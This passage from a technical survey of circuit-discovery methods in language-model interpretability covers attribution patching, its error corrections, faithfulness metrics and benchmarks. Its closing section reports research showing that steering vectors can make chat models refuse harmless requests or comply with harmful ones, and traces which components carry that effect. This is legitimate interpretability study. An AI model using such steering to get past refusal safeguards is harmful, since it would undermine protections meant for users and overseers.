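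Kramár and colleagues compared methods by how many forward passes each needed to find the most important nodes and confirm them with exact patches. They used Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Plain attribution patching did better than every alternative they tried, including exact patches of random groups of nodes, and AtP\* improved on it. GradDrop was most useful for single pairs of prompts, because cancellation tends to depend on the prompt and averaging over many prompts already reduces it. For such averages, Kramár and colleagues recommend recomputing attention for queries and keys but omitting GradDrop, and using the plain method for neurons.

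The AtP\* paper evaluates how well the scores rank nodes, not how closely they match the exact effects. Nearly all its experiments patch corrupted values into clean runs. AtP\* did notably worse on the two-name task when clean values were patched into corrupted runs, and the paper offers no satisfactory explanation.

Since AtP\* can still miss nodes, Kramár and colleagues added a check that patches random subsets of nodes and compares the average effect of subsets with and without a given node. A statistical test then gives an upper bound, at a chosen confidence level, on the effect of any node outside the top of the ranking. The check relies on node effects being roughly additive, which is least likely where nodes interact strongly.

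### The same errors on single edges

Scoring edges measures a source's routes separately. In the cancellation example, the edge to the output scores −5 and the edge to the compensating layer scores +5, so both rank highly. Kramár and colleagues therefore leave GradDrop out of their proposal for edges, where it would also multiply the computation needed to combine sources with endpoints by about half the number of layers.

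Cancellation can still occur after the endpoint, because the endpoint gradient sums the effects along all routes from there to the output. If those effects cancel, every edge into that endpoint scores near zero. Kramár and colleagues point out that the opposing effects will show up in the endpoint's outgoing edges. Those edges identify the node but not its sources, so a circuit that contains only the highest-scoring edges could include the node without the inputs that drive it.

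The softmax problem remains for edges, so Kramár and colleagues keep the query and key correction. It takes more computation for edges because each source changes the scores by a different amount, so the sources can't share one gradient per endpoint. By their formula, scoring the edges into queries and keys of GPT-2 small takes about 10 times as many multiplications as plain EAP for a 20-token prompt, and about 100 times as many for 1,000 tokens. They did not test how much the correction improves edge scores. They also propose a similar correction for edges into MLP neurons, which can also start in a flat region.

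Recomputing the attention weights does not help when several sources share the change. Suppose six sources each lower $s$ by 2, together taking it from 6 to −6. Corrupting one edge changes the metric by −0.12, so the six exact effects add up to −0.74, but corrupting all six edges together changes it by −7.96. Exact patching of one edge at a time therefore underestimates the effects of these sources, as AtP\* does. Averaging gradients along the joint change, as EAP-IG does, would give each source a sixth of the total, −1.33.

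### The scale in layer normalisation

The exact gradient of layer normalisation, given earlier, has no component parallel to the stream. This is correct when a change only stretches the stream, because normalisation undoes the stretch, but it is misleading when a patch replaces most of the stream.

Kramár and colleagues analyse a simplified normalisation, $N(x) = x / \lVert x \rVert$, which divides a vector by its length. Suppose the clean stream is $(1, 0)$, where the first number supports "Mary" and the second "John". The derivative with respect to the first number is zero at this point, so the gradient-based estimate of the effect of changing it is also zero. The alternative is to freeze the scale, which means treating $\lVert x \rVert$ as a constant so that the normalisation becomes linear.

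| Patched stream | Exact output | Gradient estimate | Frozen scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.9, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.9, 0) |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.99, 0.11) | (1, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.1) |

In the first row, the patch replaces "Mary" with "John". The gradient includes the effect of adding "John" but not of removing "Mary", so it captures only half of the change in the difference between them. Freezing the scale gives the exact answer because the clean and corrupted streams have the same length. This supports freezing the scale, especially for patches of the whole residual stream.

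The other two rows are more like a patch of one head, which changes a small part of the stream. The ordinary gradient is more accurate for these rows, because normalisation undoes most of the loss in the first number, an effect that freezing the scale leaves out. In their simplified model, Kramár and colleagues find that freezing nearly always helps when the clean and patched streams are more than 60 degrees apart, and often hurts when the angle is smaller. They expect freezing to be unhelpful for almost all the heads and neurons they studied. By the same reasoning, it should seldom help with single edges, which usually change even less of the stream.

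A more basic objection is that a model may use the scale as part of its computation. Suppose the final stream is $(10, 10)$, the metric is 4 times the first number after normalisation, and a component wrote the second number. That component adds nothing to the metric directly, but its output lengthens the stream, so normalisation shrinks everything else and the model becomes less confident. If the corrupted prompt sets the component's output to 0, the metric rises from 2.83 to 4, an exact effect of +1.17. The ordinary gradient gives +1.41, while a frozen scale gives 0. Freezing the scale can therefore hide a component whose only effect is to adjust confidence.

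### Changing the backward rules

Relevance patching, which Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) introduced in *RelP*, combines a frozen scale with other changes to the backward pass. It multiplies the change in an activation by a coefficient, as attribution patching does, but the coefficient comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for explaining neural networks. That technique divides an output among its inputs so that the shares add up to the whole. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues use three special rules:

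- Normalisation layers treat the scale as a constant.
- For GELU, which multiplies its input $x$ by a factor $\Phi(x)$ between 0 and 1, the program holds $\Phi(x)$ constant.
- Where a layer multiplies two quantities that both depend on the stream, as the gated MLP layers of newer models do, each receives half of its ordinary gradient.

The last rule prevents double counting. In the two-layer network, $f_1$ multiplies its input by itself, so its ordinary slope at 3 is 6. Halving that gives 3, so the edge $f_0 \to f_1$ scores −6 and the edge from the input to $f_1$ scores −3. EAP-IG gives the same scores, which add up to the joint effect of −9. This agreement depends on the corrupted values being zero in this example.

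The GELU rule does not solve saturation. For the neuron whose input falls from 2 to −4, it improves the estimate from −6.51 to −5.86, still far from the exact −1.95. When the input rises from −4 to 2, the estimate stays near zero because $\Phi(-4)$ is almost zero, although the exact effect is +1.95.

Even so, the rules improved the estimates considerably in practice. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching and relevance patching with exact node patches on 100 prompt pairs for the two-name task, in eight models. The table gives the correlations for four of the models, with attribution patching first.

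| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.20 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.01 → 0.96 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.91 → 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.62 |

Relevance patching did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons and needs the same three passes as attribution patching. The gains for the residual stream are what we would expect if freezing the scale helps, though the experiment changed several rules at once. Some of the improvement for MLP outputs comes from GPT-2's first MLP layer, which Nanda had already found hard to estimate. The results for Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, are much weaker.

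In a second experiment, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues looked for circuits in Pythia-70M that match verbs to singular or plural subjects. The nodes were features, directions in the model's activations that a separate network had learned to identify. Relevance patching used far less computation than integrated gradients with ten steps and found circuits that were about as faithful.

*Dual Path Attribution* (Jantsch, Koh et al., ICML 2026) does not use a corrupted prompt. Its method starts from one token's unembedding vector, the direction in the final residual stream that raises that token's logit, and carries it backwards through the model. A component's score is the dot product of its output with the vector that reaches it. The score therefore measures the component's contribution to the logit, not the effect of switching to another prompt.

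The "dual paths" are content and control. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026), which describes essentially the same method, explains how each layer divides the vector between them. In attention, half goes to the value, with the attention pattern held fixed, and a quarter each to the query and key. In a gated MLP layer, half goes to the content and half to the gate that controls how much of the content passes.

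On Llama-3.1-8B, scoring components for a set of questions about long passages took 129 seconds, compared with 5,371 seconds for exact patching. For short factual prompts, scoring took 5 seconds and exact patching took 15. Jantsch and colleagues also checked the scores of all 1,024 attention heads against exact patches on the two-name task. The correlation was 0.80, and the two methods shared 14 of their top 20 heads. The rank correlation across all heads was lower, at 0.39, mainly because about 900 of them have almost no effect.

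In a separate test on the same task, Jantsch and colleagues kept or removed the top-ranked heads and neurons and measured the probability of the right answer. Their method scored 86.9, slightly above attribution patching's 84.4, but ranking heads by the size of their activations scored 92.9. They attribute part of the shortfall to explaining a single logit, which misses components that help by suppressing other answers. Saturated attention also remains a problem, because the query and key paths use the ordinary slope of the softmax, which is close to zero for the head that puts 99.75% of its attention on "Mary".

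### Freezing the attention pattern

If a program freezes both the attention weights and the normalisation scales at their clean values, information moves between tokens linearly. With $\tilde{x}_j$ for the stream at position $j$ divided by its frozen scale, a head's output is

$$\mathrm{out}_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, \tilde{x}_j$$

and every factor except $\tilde{x}_j$ is now a constant. The attribution graphs that Anthropic introduced in 2025 use this simplification. They also replace the MLP layers with transcoders, networks that imitate an MLP layer using features that people can interpret more easily. A feature's influence on the input of a later one then passes only through linear steps, so its strength is simply the feature's activation times a fixed weight. There is no curvature along the connection, and a gradient gives its exact strength.

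That exactness applies to the frozen model. In the example with "Mary" and "John", a source that raises the value at "Mary" by 2 still gets the correct score, +2.0. But a source that changes the query so that the head attends to "John" instead of "Mary" scores 0, although its exact effect in the real model is −7.96. The graph can show what a head carried from one token to another, but not why the head attended to the token it read from.

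For some tasks this is the main thing a researcher wants to know. *Progress on Attention*, an informal update by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues on Anthropic's interpretability team, gives the example of a multiple-choice question, where the model has to choose which option to attend to. In their view, all the interesting logic is in that choice. They added features for the outputs of attention layers, which helped to locate each step at a particular layer and token but did not explain how the attention patterns form. They were also experimenting with pairs of separate query and key features, each pair meant to account for part of the attention score.

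### Learning the error from exact patches

Unlike the remedies above, the Guided-AP method in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* does not require knowing which operation causes the error. It has two versions.

The first works on a single prompt and relies on many components having errors of the same sign:

1. Sort the components by the size of their estimated effects and divide them into eight equal groups.
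2. Patch a small sample from every group exactly, and find the median error of the estimates.
3. Add that median to the estimates of all unmeasured components.
4. Spend the rest of the budget on exact patches of the components with the largest estimates.

The median error has to come from a representative sample of components. Taking it from the components with the largest estimates made the results worse in most of the settings tested, and nearly doubled the error on the two-name task in Gemma-2-9B.

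With 256 exact patches per layer, Guided-AP reduced the average error for neurons in Gemma-2-9B by 17% to 26% across three tasks, compared with using the same computing time only for exact patches of the largest estimates. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the reduction was 14% to 18%, and exact patching of the largest estimates took 6 to 15 times as long to reach the same accuracy. The advantage depends on the accuracy required. When the error in Gemma-2-9B had to be below 1%, Guided-AP was 7.9 times faster on the two-name task but slower on subject-verb agreement, and it did not reach the target on factual recall.

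The correction matters less for finding a circuit than these figures suggest. It adds the same number to every unmeasured estimate, so their order stays the same, although positive and negative effects may swap places in a ranking by absolute value. Both approaches already found nearly all of the ten largest effects.

The second version learns a separate correction for each component from earlier prompts of the same task. On factual recall, this reduced the error in attention heads' average effects by 75% to 79% in two Qwen models, without any exact patches on the new prompts. But on the two-name task in Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the error by 52%. The exact measurements came mainly from prompts where a head's estimated effect was large, and the errors on those prompts were probably not typical of the head's average.

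The computation spent on the earlier prompts also has to be recovered through savings on later ones. Where correcting average effects helped, the projected break-even point was between 500 and 2,700 prompts. Learning which heads to patch exactly on each new prompt took between 1,900 and 24,000 prompts to break even, and in some cases never did. These tests covered only nodes. A model has far more edges than nodes, so learning a separate correction for every edge would require many more exact patches.

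## Whether the highest-scoring edges form a faithful circuit

An edge score estimates the effect of corrupting that edge alone, while testing a circuit means corrupting every edge outside it at once. A set of high-scoring edges can fail this test for three reasons, each of which needs its own fix: the scores may be inaccurate, they may rank the edges in an unhelpful order, or effects measured one at a time may not predict what happens when thousands of edges change together.

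### Exact scores that select the wrong edge

Suppose that on the clean prompt, sources A and B each send 1 to a node $v$, which outputs the sum of its inputs, capped at 1. A third source, D, sends 0.3 directly to the output. All three sources send 0 on the corrupted prompt. The metric is the sum at the output, which is 1.3 on the clean prompt. Every circuit considered here includes the edge from $v$ to the output.

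| Edge | Exact effect of corrupting it | EAP score | EAP-IG score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → $v$ | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| B → $v$ | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| D → output | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

Corrupting only A or only B changes nothing, because the other still brings $v$ up to its limit. EAP estimates all three effects exactly. But a circuit with only D, the highest-scoring edge, outputs 0.3, or 23% of the full metric, while a circuit with only A outputs 1, or 77%.

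EAP-IG, which averages gradients between the two prompts, gets the individual effects of A and B wrong, but its top-scoring edge is the better first choice. Its second-highest edge is a poor choice, because keeping both A and B still gives 1, whereas keeping A and D gives 1.3.

Accurate scores are not necessary for a good circuit. If a method doubled every score, its estimates would be wrong, but it would select the same edges.

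### From a ranking to a circuit

The simplest rule is to keep the $k$ edges with the largest absolute scores. This can keep an edge into an MLP layer but none of the edges out of it, so the kept edge has no effect. It can also keep an edge out of a head but none of the edges into it. The head then receives only corrupted values, so its output is corrupted too.

Greedy construction, described earlier for position-aware circuits, works backward from the output, so every edge it adds has a route to the output but not necessarily one from the input. After selecting edges, Hanna and colleagues remove any node that lacks a parent or a child. They found that greedy construction gave more faithful circuits than taking the top $k$ edges. Neither method reruns the model as it adds edges, so both can add an edge that an earlier one has made redundant.

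The sign of the scores also matters. A circuit that keeps only the edges supporting the right answer leaves out the components that work against that answer, so it performs the task better than the model does, which is a fault in a circuit meant to explain the model.

### Normalised faithfulness

Let $m(C)$ be the average metric when the edges in circuit $C$ carry their current values and all others carry corrupted ones. With $M$ for the full model and $\varnothing$ for the empty circuit, normalised faithfulness is

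$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

A value of 1 means the circuit matches the model's average, and 0 means it does no better than the corrupted run. Values can also exceed 1 or be negative.

A circuit's faithfulness score depends on the corrupted prompts. GPT-2 small's average logit difference on the two-name task is 3.56. Suppose a circuit reaches 1.78. Its faithfulness is 0.5 if the corrupted prompts leave the two names equally likely, but 0.75 if they reverse the preference to −3.56.

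The choice of replacement for the excluded values matters even more. In the network with A, B and D, suppose the excluded edges carry the average of their clean and corrupted values instead of the corrupted ones. A and B then each send 0.5, which is enough to bring $v$ to its limit. The empty circuit gives 1.15, and the circuit with only D gives the full 1.3, so the faithfulness of the D circuit rises from 23% to 100%.

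Miller and colleagues found that published faithfulness measures are sensitive to choices such as what values the excluded edges carry. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) searched five Pythia models for the edges that copy a repeated sequence of tokens. They used several sets of prompts and found a core of edges that appeared for every set. Adding the edges specific to one set raised Pythia-1.4B's accuracy on that set by 76 percentage points when the excluded edges carried values from a corrupted prompt, 14 points when they carried average values, and 0.4 points when they carried zeros. Zeros left the larger models barely able to do the task, whichever edges the circuit contained.

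The result also depends on whether the test corrupts single edges or whole nodes. Many studies keep all of a node's outgoing edges if the circuit contains at least one of them. For the core in Pythia-1.4B, accuracy was 85 points higher under this more lenient test than when only the selected edges were kept. A researcher who selects edges but evaluates nodes is testing a much larger circuit than the one reported.

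### Agreement with circuits found by hand

Syed and colleagues instead tested whether EAP recovers circuits that people had already found. They compared it with ACDC on the two-name, year and docstring tasks. For each method, they varied the cut-off and plotted the share of the manual circuit it recovered against the share of the rest of the model it wrongly included. The area under this curve is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one.

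EAP had the best average area and the largest area on two of the three tasks, while ACDC with KL divergence had the largest on the third. Recovering a circuit only requires most of its edges to rank above most of the others, so EAP can do well even though it approximates the patching that ACDC does exactly and its scores matched exact patches poorly on the docstring task. On the two-name task, only six edges outside the manual circuit had scores beyond ±0.25.

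The measure can make a method look better than it is when true edges are rare. Conmy and colleagues' reconstruction of the manual circuit for the year task contains 262 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges. A method that found all 262 but also wrongly included 1% of the rest would have an almost perfect curve, even though 322 of the 584 edges it selected would be wrong.

On the docstring task, running ACDC on the edges that EAP kept worked better than EAP alone. Syed and colleagues had found that EAP overestimates some effects, and ACDC's exact patching can remove edges that EAP kept for that reason. ACDC also keeps removed edges corrupted while it tests the remaining ones, so it can respond to redundancy, which a fixed ranking cannot do. However, ACDC cannot restore an edge that EAP discarded.

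Syed and colleagues acknowledge that manual circuits are imperfect and exist only for tasks that someone has already studied. Hanna and colleagues make a stronger objection, that a circuit can overlap heavily with the correct circuit and still not work. For example, omitting the edge from the embedding to the first MLP layer barely changes the overlap but can stop the circuit from working, because that edge is often essential.

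They tested this by running circuits for one task on another. The circuit for naming a word's category and the circuit for naming a capital's country had a node overlap of 0.58 (nodes in both, divided by nodes in either). The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capital task, but the capital circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.2 on the category task. Overlap cannot predict this difference because it is the same in both directions. The difference probably arises because the category circuit is much larger. Across all pairs of tasks, overlap and faithfulness were strongly correlated, at 0.86, but mainly because faithfulness is easy to predict when overlap is very low or very high.

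### How faithful the circuits are

Hanna and colleagues compared circuits built greedily from EAP, EAP-IG and exact edge scores on six tasks in GPT-2 small. They looked for circuits with 1–2% of the edges and a faithfulness of at least 0.85.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Two names | EAP and EAP-IG level off at about 0.6; exact scores quickly pass 0.8 |
| Gender bias | EAP and EAP-IG pass 0.8, but exact scores do better up to 500 edges |
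| Years | EAP-IG leads EAP by about 0.1 in small circuits |
| Capitals and countries | EAP-IG leads EAP by at least 0.2 at every size |
| Subject-verb agreement | EAP fails completely below 1,000 edges |
| Categories | At 2,000 edges EAP is about half faithful; EAP-IG with KL divergence is fully faithful |

Selecting the highest-scoring edges can fail to produce a connected circuit, as happened with EAP on subject-verb agreement. EAP scored the edge from the embedding to the first MLP layer too low, and its circuits of 100 and 200 edges contained so many heads without inputs that removing the unconnected parts left nothing.

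Exact patching did not always produce the best circuit. On the category task, neither version of it matched EAP-IG with KL divergence. Hanna and colleagues caution that the EAP-IG circuit may owe some of its performance to leaving out heads that make the right answer less likely. Even so, their results agree with the small network above that scoring each edge exactly does not guarantee the best circuit.

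### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Studies that use different prompts, circuit sizes and replacement values are hard to compare. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the paper that introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, fixed these choices for four kinds of task and four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B. The benchmark tests circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, and combines the results into two scores:

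$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 \left|1 - f(C_k)\right| dk$$

where $C_k$ is the circuit with a proportion $k$ of the edges. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) rewards circuits that do the task well, so higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) rewards circuits that behave like the model, so 0 is best. If every circuit had a faithfulness of 1.2, the CPR would be 1.2 and the CMD 0.2.

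The table gives CMD and then CPR for five methods. The last two were entries in the competition that *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes. The figures date from November 2025 or earlier, and the leaderboard has remained open since.

| Method | Two names, GPT-2 small | Two names, Qwen2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 / 2.30 | 0.49 / 1.21 | 0.36 / 0.85 |
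| EAP | 0.03 / 1.20 | 0.15 / 0.26 | 0.07 / 0.85 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 / 1.85 | 0.02 / 1.63 | 0.08 / 1.16 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 0.03 / 2.43 | 0.02 / 1.88 | 0.04 / 1.19 |
| Sign filtering and optimised selection | 0.02 / 1.89 | 0.01 / 1.71 | 0.08 / 1.04 |

The CPR and CMD in a cell cannot come from the same circuits, because faithfulness cannot average 2.30 if its average distance from 1 is only 0.02. The high CPR probably comes from ranking edges by signed score, which leaves out the opposing edges, and the low CMD from ranking them by absolute score.

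Exact patching does very well on GPT-2 small and badly on Qwen2.5. Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it takes so long, which may account for some of the difference. They also point out that it tests each edge separately, so it may not predict the effect of removing many edges together. On a model they trained to contain a known circuit, exact patching ranked the true edges worse than chance, with an area under the curve of 0.28, compared with 0.73 for EAP. Learning a mask over all the edges at once takes joint effects into account, but the only method of that kind in the original comparison did worse on average than EAP-IG, which had the best average of all the methods.

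The hybrid ensemble averages the scores of EAP, two versions of EAP-IG and a mask trained from an EAP-IG starting point, and it had the highest CPR in all three columns. The last method in the table, entered by Nikankin and colleagues, changes how edges are selected instead of changing the gradients. They recomputed EAP-IG scores on resampled prompts and discarded edges whose sign was unstable. They reserved a fixed share of the circuit for the highest positive scores, chose the rest by absolute value, and used an optimisation program to pick the whole set together instead of adding one edge at a time. Arad and colleagues suggest that dropping inconsistent edges makes the circuit behave more like the model. However, on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1-8B, this method had a CMD of 0.45, worse than 0.14 for EAP-IG and 0.09 for EAP.

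Both scores depend mostly on large circuits. Four fifths of each integral comes from circuits that keep at least 20% of the edges, far too many to interpret. A method whose circuits were useless up to 1% of the edges and perfect from 2% upwards would have a CMD of about 0.015. The small differences between the best entries are therefore weak evidence about circuits with a few hundred edges.

At smaller sizes, gradient-based circuits can do much worse. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared EAP-IG with ACDC on their copying task, where a circuit has to rank the right token above every other token in the vocabulary.

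| Model | ACDC accuracy | EAP-IG, same number of edges | EAP-IG, larger circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 92% | 15% | 49% (2 times the edges) |
| Pythia-410M | 96% | 9% | 58% (3 times) |
| Pythia-1B | 93% | 6% | 58% (3 times) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 88% | 2% | 60% (5 times) |

ACDC's circuit for Pythia-1.4B had about 2.8% of the edges, and circuits in that size range carry little weight in the benchmark. ACDC also has an advantage because it selects edges under the same joint corruption that the test applies. Bayat Makou and colleagues add that ranking edges independently can produce a circuit with disconnected pieces, so a better selection rule might close part of the gap.

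### Recovering redundant edges

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, attribute much of what circuit searches miss to redundancy. They add an ADDER gate, in which each edge contributes separately, to the AND and OR structures described earlier. Corrupting edges in the clean run reveals AND and ADDER edges, while restoring edges in the corrupted run reveals OR and ADDER edges.

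In the network with A, B and D, restoring A or B alone raises the metric by 1, and restoring D raises it by 0.3. Adding these effects to the absolute effects of corrupting each edge gives scores of 1 for A and B and 0.6 for D, so the redundant edges now rank first. EAP can combine both effects by taking a second set of gradients from the corrupted run, and the number of passes still doesn't grow with the number of edges. ACDC can test each edge both by corrupting it and by restoring it.

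Chen and colleagues tried this with EAP, ACDC and a mask-training method on three tasks in GPT-2 small, using circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges. They measured completeness by removing the circuit from the model. Removing a combined circuit damaged performance more than removing one found by corruption alone, and the difference was largest for EAP. This fits their analysis, in which EAP misses every edge of an OR gate while the other two methods usually find one edge. Combined circuits also varied less between random seeds. On the two-name task with 1,000 edges, combining reduced the number of edges that differed between two circuits by 22 on average for ACDC and by 90 for the mask-training method.

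Including redundant edges can make a small circuit less faithful. If the circuit has room for only two edges, the combined ranking picks A and B and reaches 77%, although A and D would reach 100%. In practice, Chen and colleagues found that combined circuits were about as faithful as those from corruption alone. Circuits found only by restoring edges were clearly less faithful.

Chen and colleagues' labels for individual edges are less reliable, because an edge counts as part of an AND gate if one search finds it and the other does not. An edge just below the cut-off in one search can therefore get the wrong label. They reduce this problem by giving both circuits the same number of edges. The labels did make sense on the two-name task, where OR gates mostly joined heads with the same role and AND gates joined heads with different roles.

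### Circuits that vary with the prompts

If several sets of edges can do the same job, a search may return a different one each time. Bayat Makou and colleagues measured how much this matters. Each of their prompts contains five random words, a sixth word, ten distractors and then the first five words again, and the model has to produce the sixth. They drew the words from four frequency bands in Pythia's training data, plus a mixed control. They ran ACDC 75 times, using three samples per condition for each of five models.

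Most of the difference between circuits for rare and common words in Pythia-1.4B came from variation between repeated searches. The average edge overlap was 0.37 for circuits from different frequency bands and 0.39 for circuits from the same band. Only 21–27% of the edges found for a band appeared in all three of its circuits.

The differences between the circuits had little to do with word frequency. In Pythia-1.4B, edges found for only one frequency band improved accuracy on the other bands 97% as much as on their own. In the four larger models, using the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy lost by using only those found in all five. Swapping circuits between samples from the same band barely changed accuracy.

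To check whether these tests miss real specialisation, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers that, depending on a cue, either copied from the prompt or recalled a memorised answer. The tests detected the difference between these two mechanisms. On the copying task, they could still have missed an advantage of one or two percentage points, or a specialisation that depends on token position, since each edge covers all positions.

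Extra edges in one of two circuits are weak evidence of a second mechanism until someone has repeated the search and run each circuit on the other's prompts. Keeping only the edges that appear in most repetitions raised accuracy by about five percentage points in this study.

To reduce the dependence on prompts, *Beyond Patching* scores components without corrupted prompts. Its method, Spectral Circuit Analysis, uses five paraphrases of each of 100 task examples and averages the gradients with respect to the model's weights over each set of paraphrases. Within each layer, it treats the attention heads and the MLP matrices separately and finds the few directions that account for 95% of the variation among the averaged gradients. A component scores highly if it contributes strongly to these directions and the gradients in its part of the layer point the same way across examples.

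On twelve tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, the resulting rankings were comparable to or better than those of EAP and EAP-IG. On the two-name task, all ten top-ranked heads belonged to the manual circuit, as they did for EAP-IG. But the method ranks nodes, so it cannot show which connections between them matter. The main experiments also measure how well the top-ranked heads account for the behaviour, not how much the ranking changes with a new set of paraphrases, so they support the method as an alternative way to rank heads more than they support the claim that it is consistent.

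### Guarantees over a range of patched values

A circuit that passes a faithfulness test with one set of replacement values may fail with slightly different ones. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, therefore use proofs instead of testing sampled values. They call a circuit patching-robust if its output stays within a tolerance $\delta$ of the model's output for every set of values that the excluded components can take on inputs from a continuous region, such as all images close to a given one.

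To check this, they place a copy of the circuit beside the full network. The copy receives the original input, while its excluded components take their values from the full network running on a second input. A verification program then tries to prove that no second input in the region makes the two outputs differ too much. The search removes a component only if the proof succeeds with that component excluded.

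| Image data | Circuits found with zeros | Circuits found with averages | Certified circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 46% robust | 33% robust | 100% |
| MNIST (digits) | 58% | 56% | 100% |
| GTSRB (road signs) | 38% | 41% | 100% |
| TaxiNet (runways) | 57% | 63% | 100% |

The circuits certified as robust were about the same size as the others but took far longer to produce. A CIFAR-10 circuit took about 90 minutes, compared with a fraction of a second without certification. The networks were small vision models, with circuits made of neurons or image filters. Current verification programs cannot handle large language models.

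Hadad and colleagues also show that searches like ACDC can stop too early. Suppose a circuit contains one component that computes the answer and two that cancel each other. Removing either of the two breaks the circuit, so a search that removes one component at a time keeps both, even though the circuit would still work without them. They prove that the search cannot stop too early in this way if adding components to a faithful circuit always leaves it faithful, and they give conditions on the ranges of inputs and patched values under which that holds. With ordinary faithfulness scores, this requirement can fail, because adding a head that opposes the right answer can lower the score.

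### An application: how steering changes refusals

Adding a fixed vector to the residual stream at one layer can make a chat model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it can make the model comply with harmful ones. *What Drives Representation Steering?* uses edge scores to study which later components carry this effect in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B.

The two runs process the same text, one with the steering vector and one without, so no corrupted prompt is needed. EAP-IG averages the gradients over increasing strengths of the vector. The metric is the logit of the steered model's next-token choice minus the logit of the unsteered model's choice. The study computed it at every position in a response where the two choices differ.

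Greedy construction from these scores gave circuits with 8–11% of the edges after the steering layer and a faithfulness of at least 0.85. The remaining edges alone had a faithfulness near zero. The researchers then compared steering vectors produced by three methods. The vectors pointed in quite different directions, but their circuits overlapped by about 90% or more. Because overlap alone could mislead, the researchers also ran each vector with the circuits found for the others, and faithfulness stayed high. Random circuits of twice the size had a faithfulness below 0.1.

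Almost none of the highest-scoring edges led into queries or keys, which suggested that steering changes what heads copy rather than where they attend. The scores were inconclusive, though, because gradients can miss large effects on saturated attention, and many small changes to attention could add up.

The researchers therefore intervened directly during generation. Before each token, they ran the model without steering, saved all its attention weights, and substituted them into the steered run. They also tried replacing the values, or subtracting the steering vector from the inputs to particular components.

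| Intervention on the steered run | Average loss of steering effect |
|---|---|
| Attention weights from the unsteered run | 8.8% |
| Values from the unsteered run | 64.0% |
| Vector subtracted from the input to every value | 47.0% |
| Vector subtracted from the input to every MLP layer | 45.2% |

Steering still worked when it could not directly alter any attention weights, which is much stronger evidence than the missing edges. However, the loss reached 15% for Llama 3.2 on harmful requests. The unsteered run also processes the text that the steered model has already written, so steering can still influence attention through that text.
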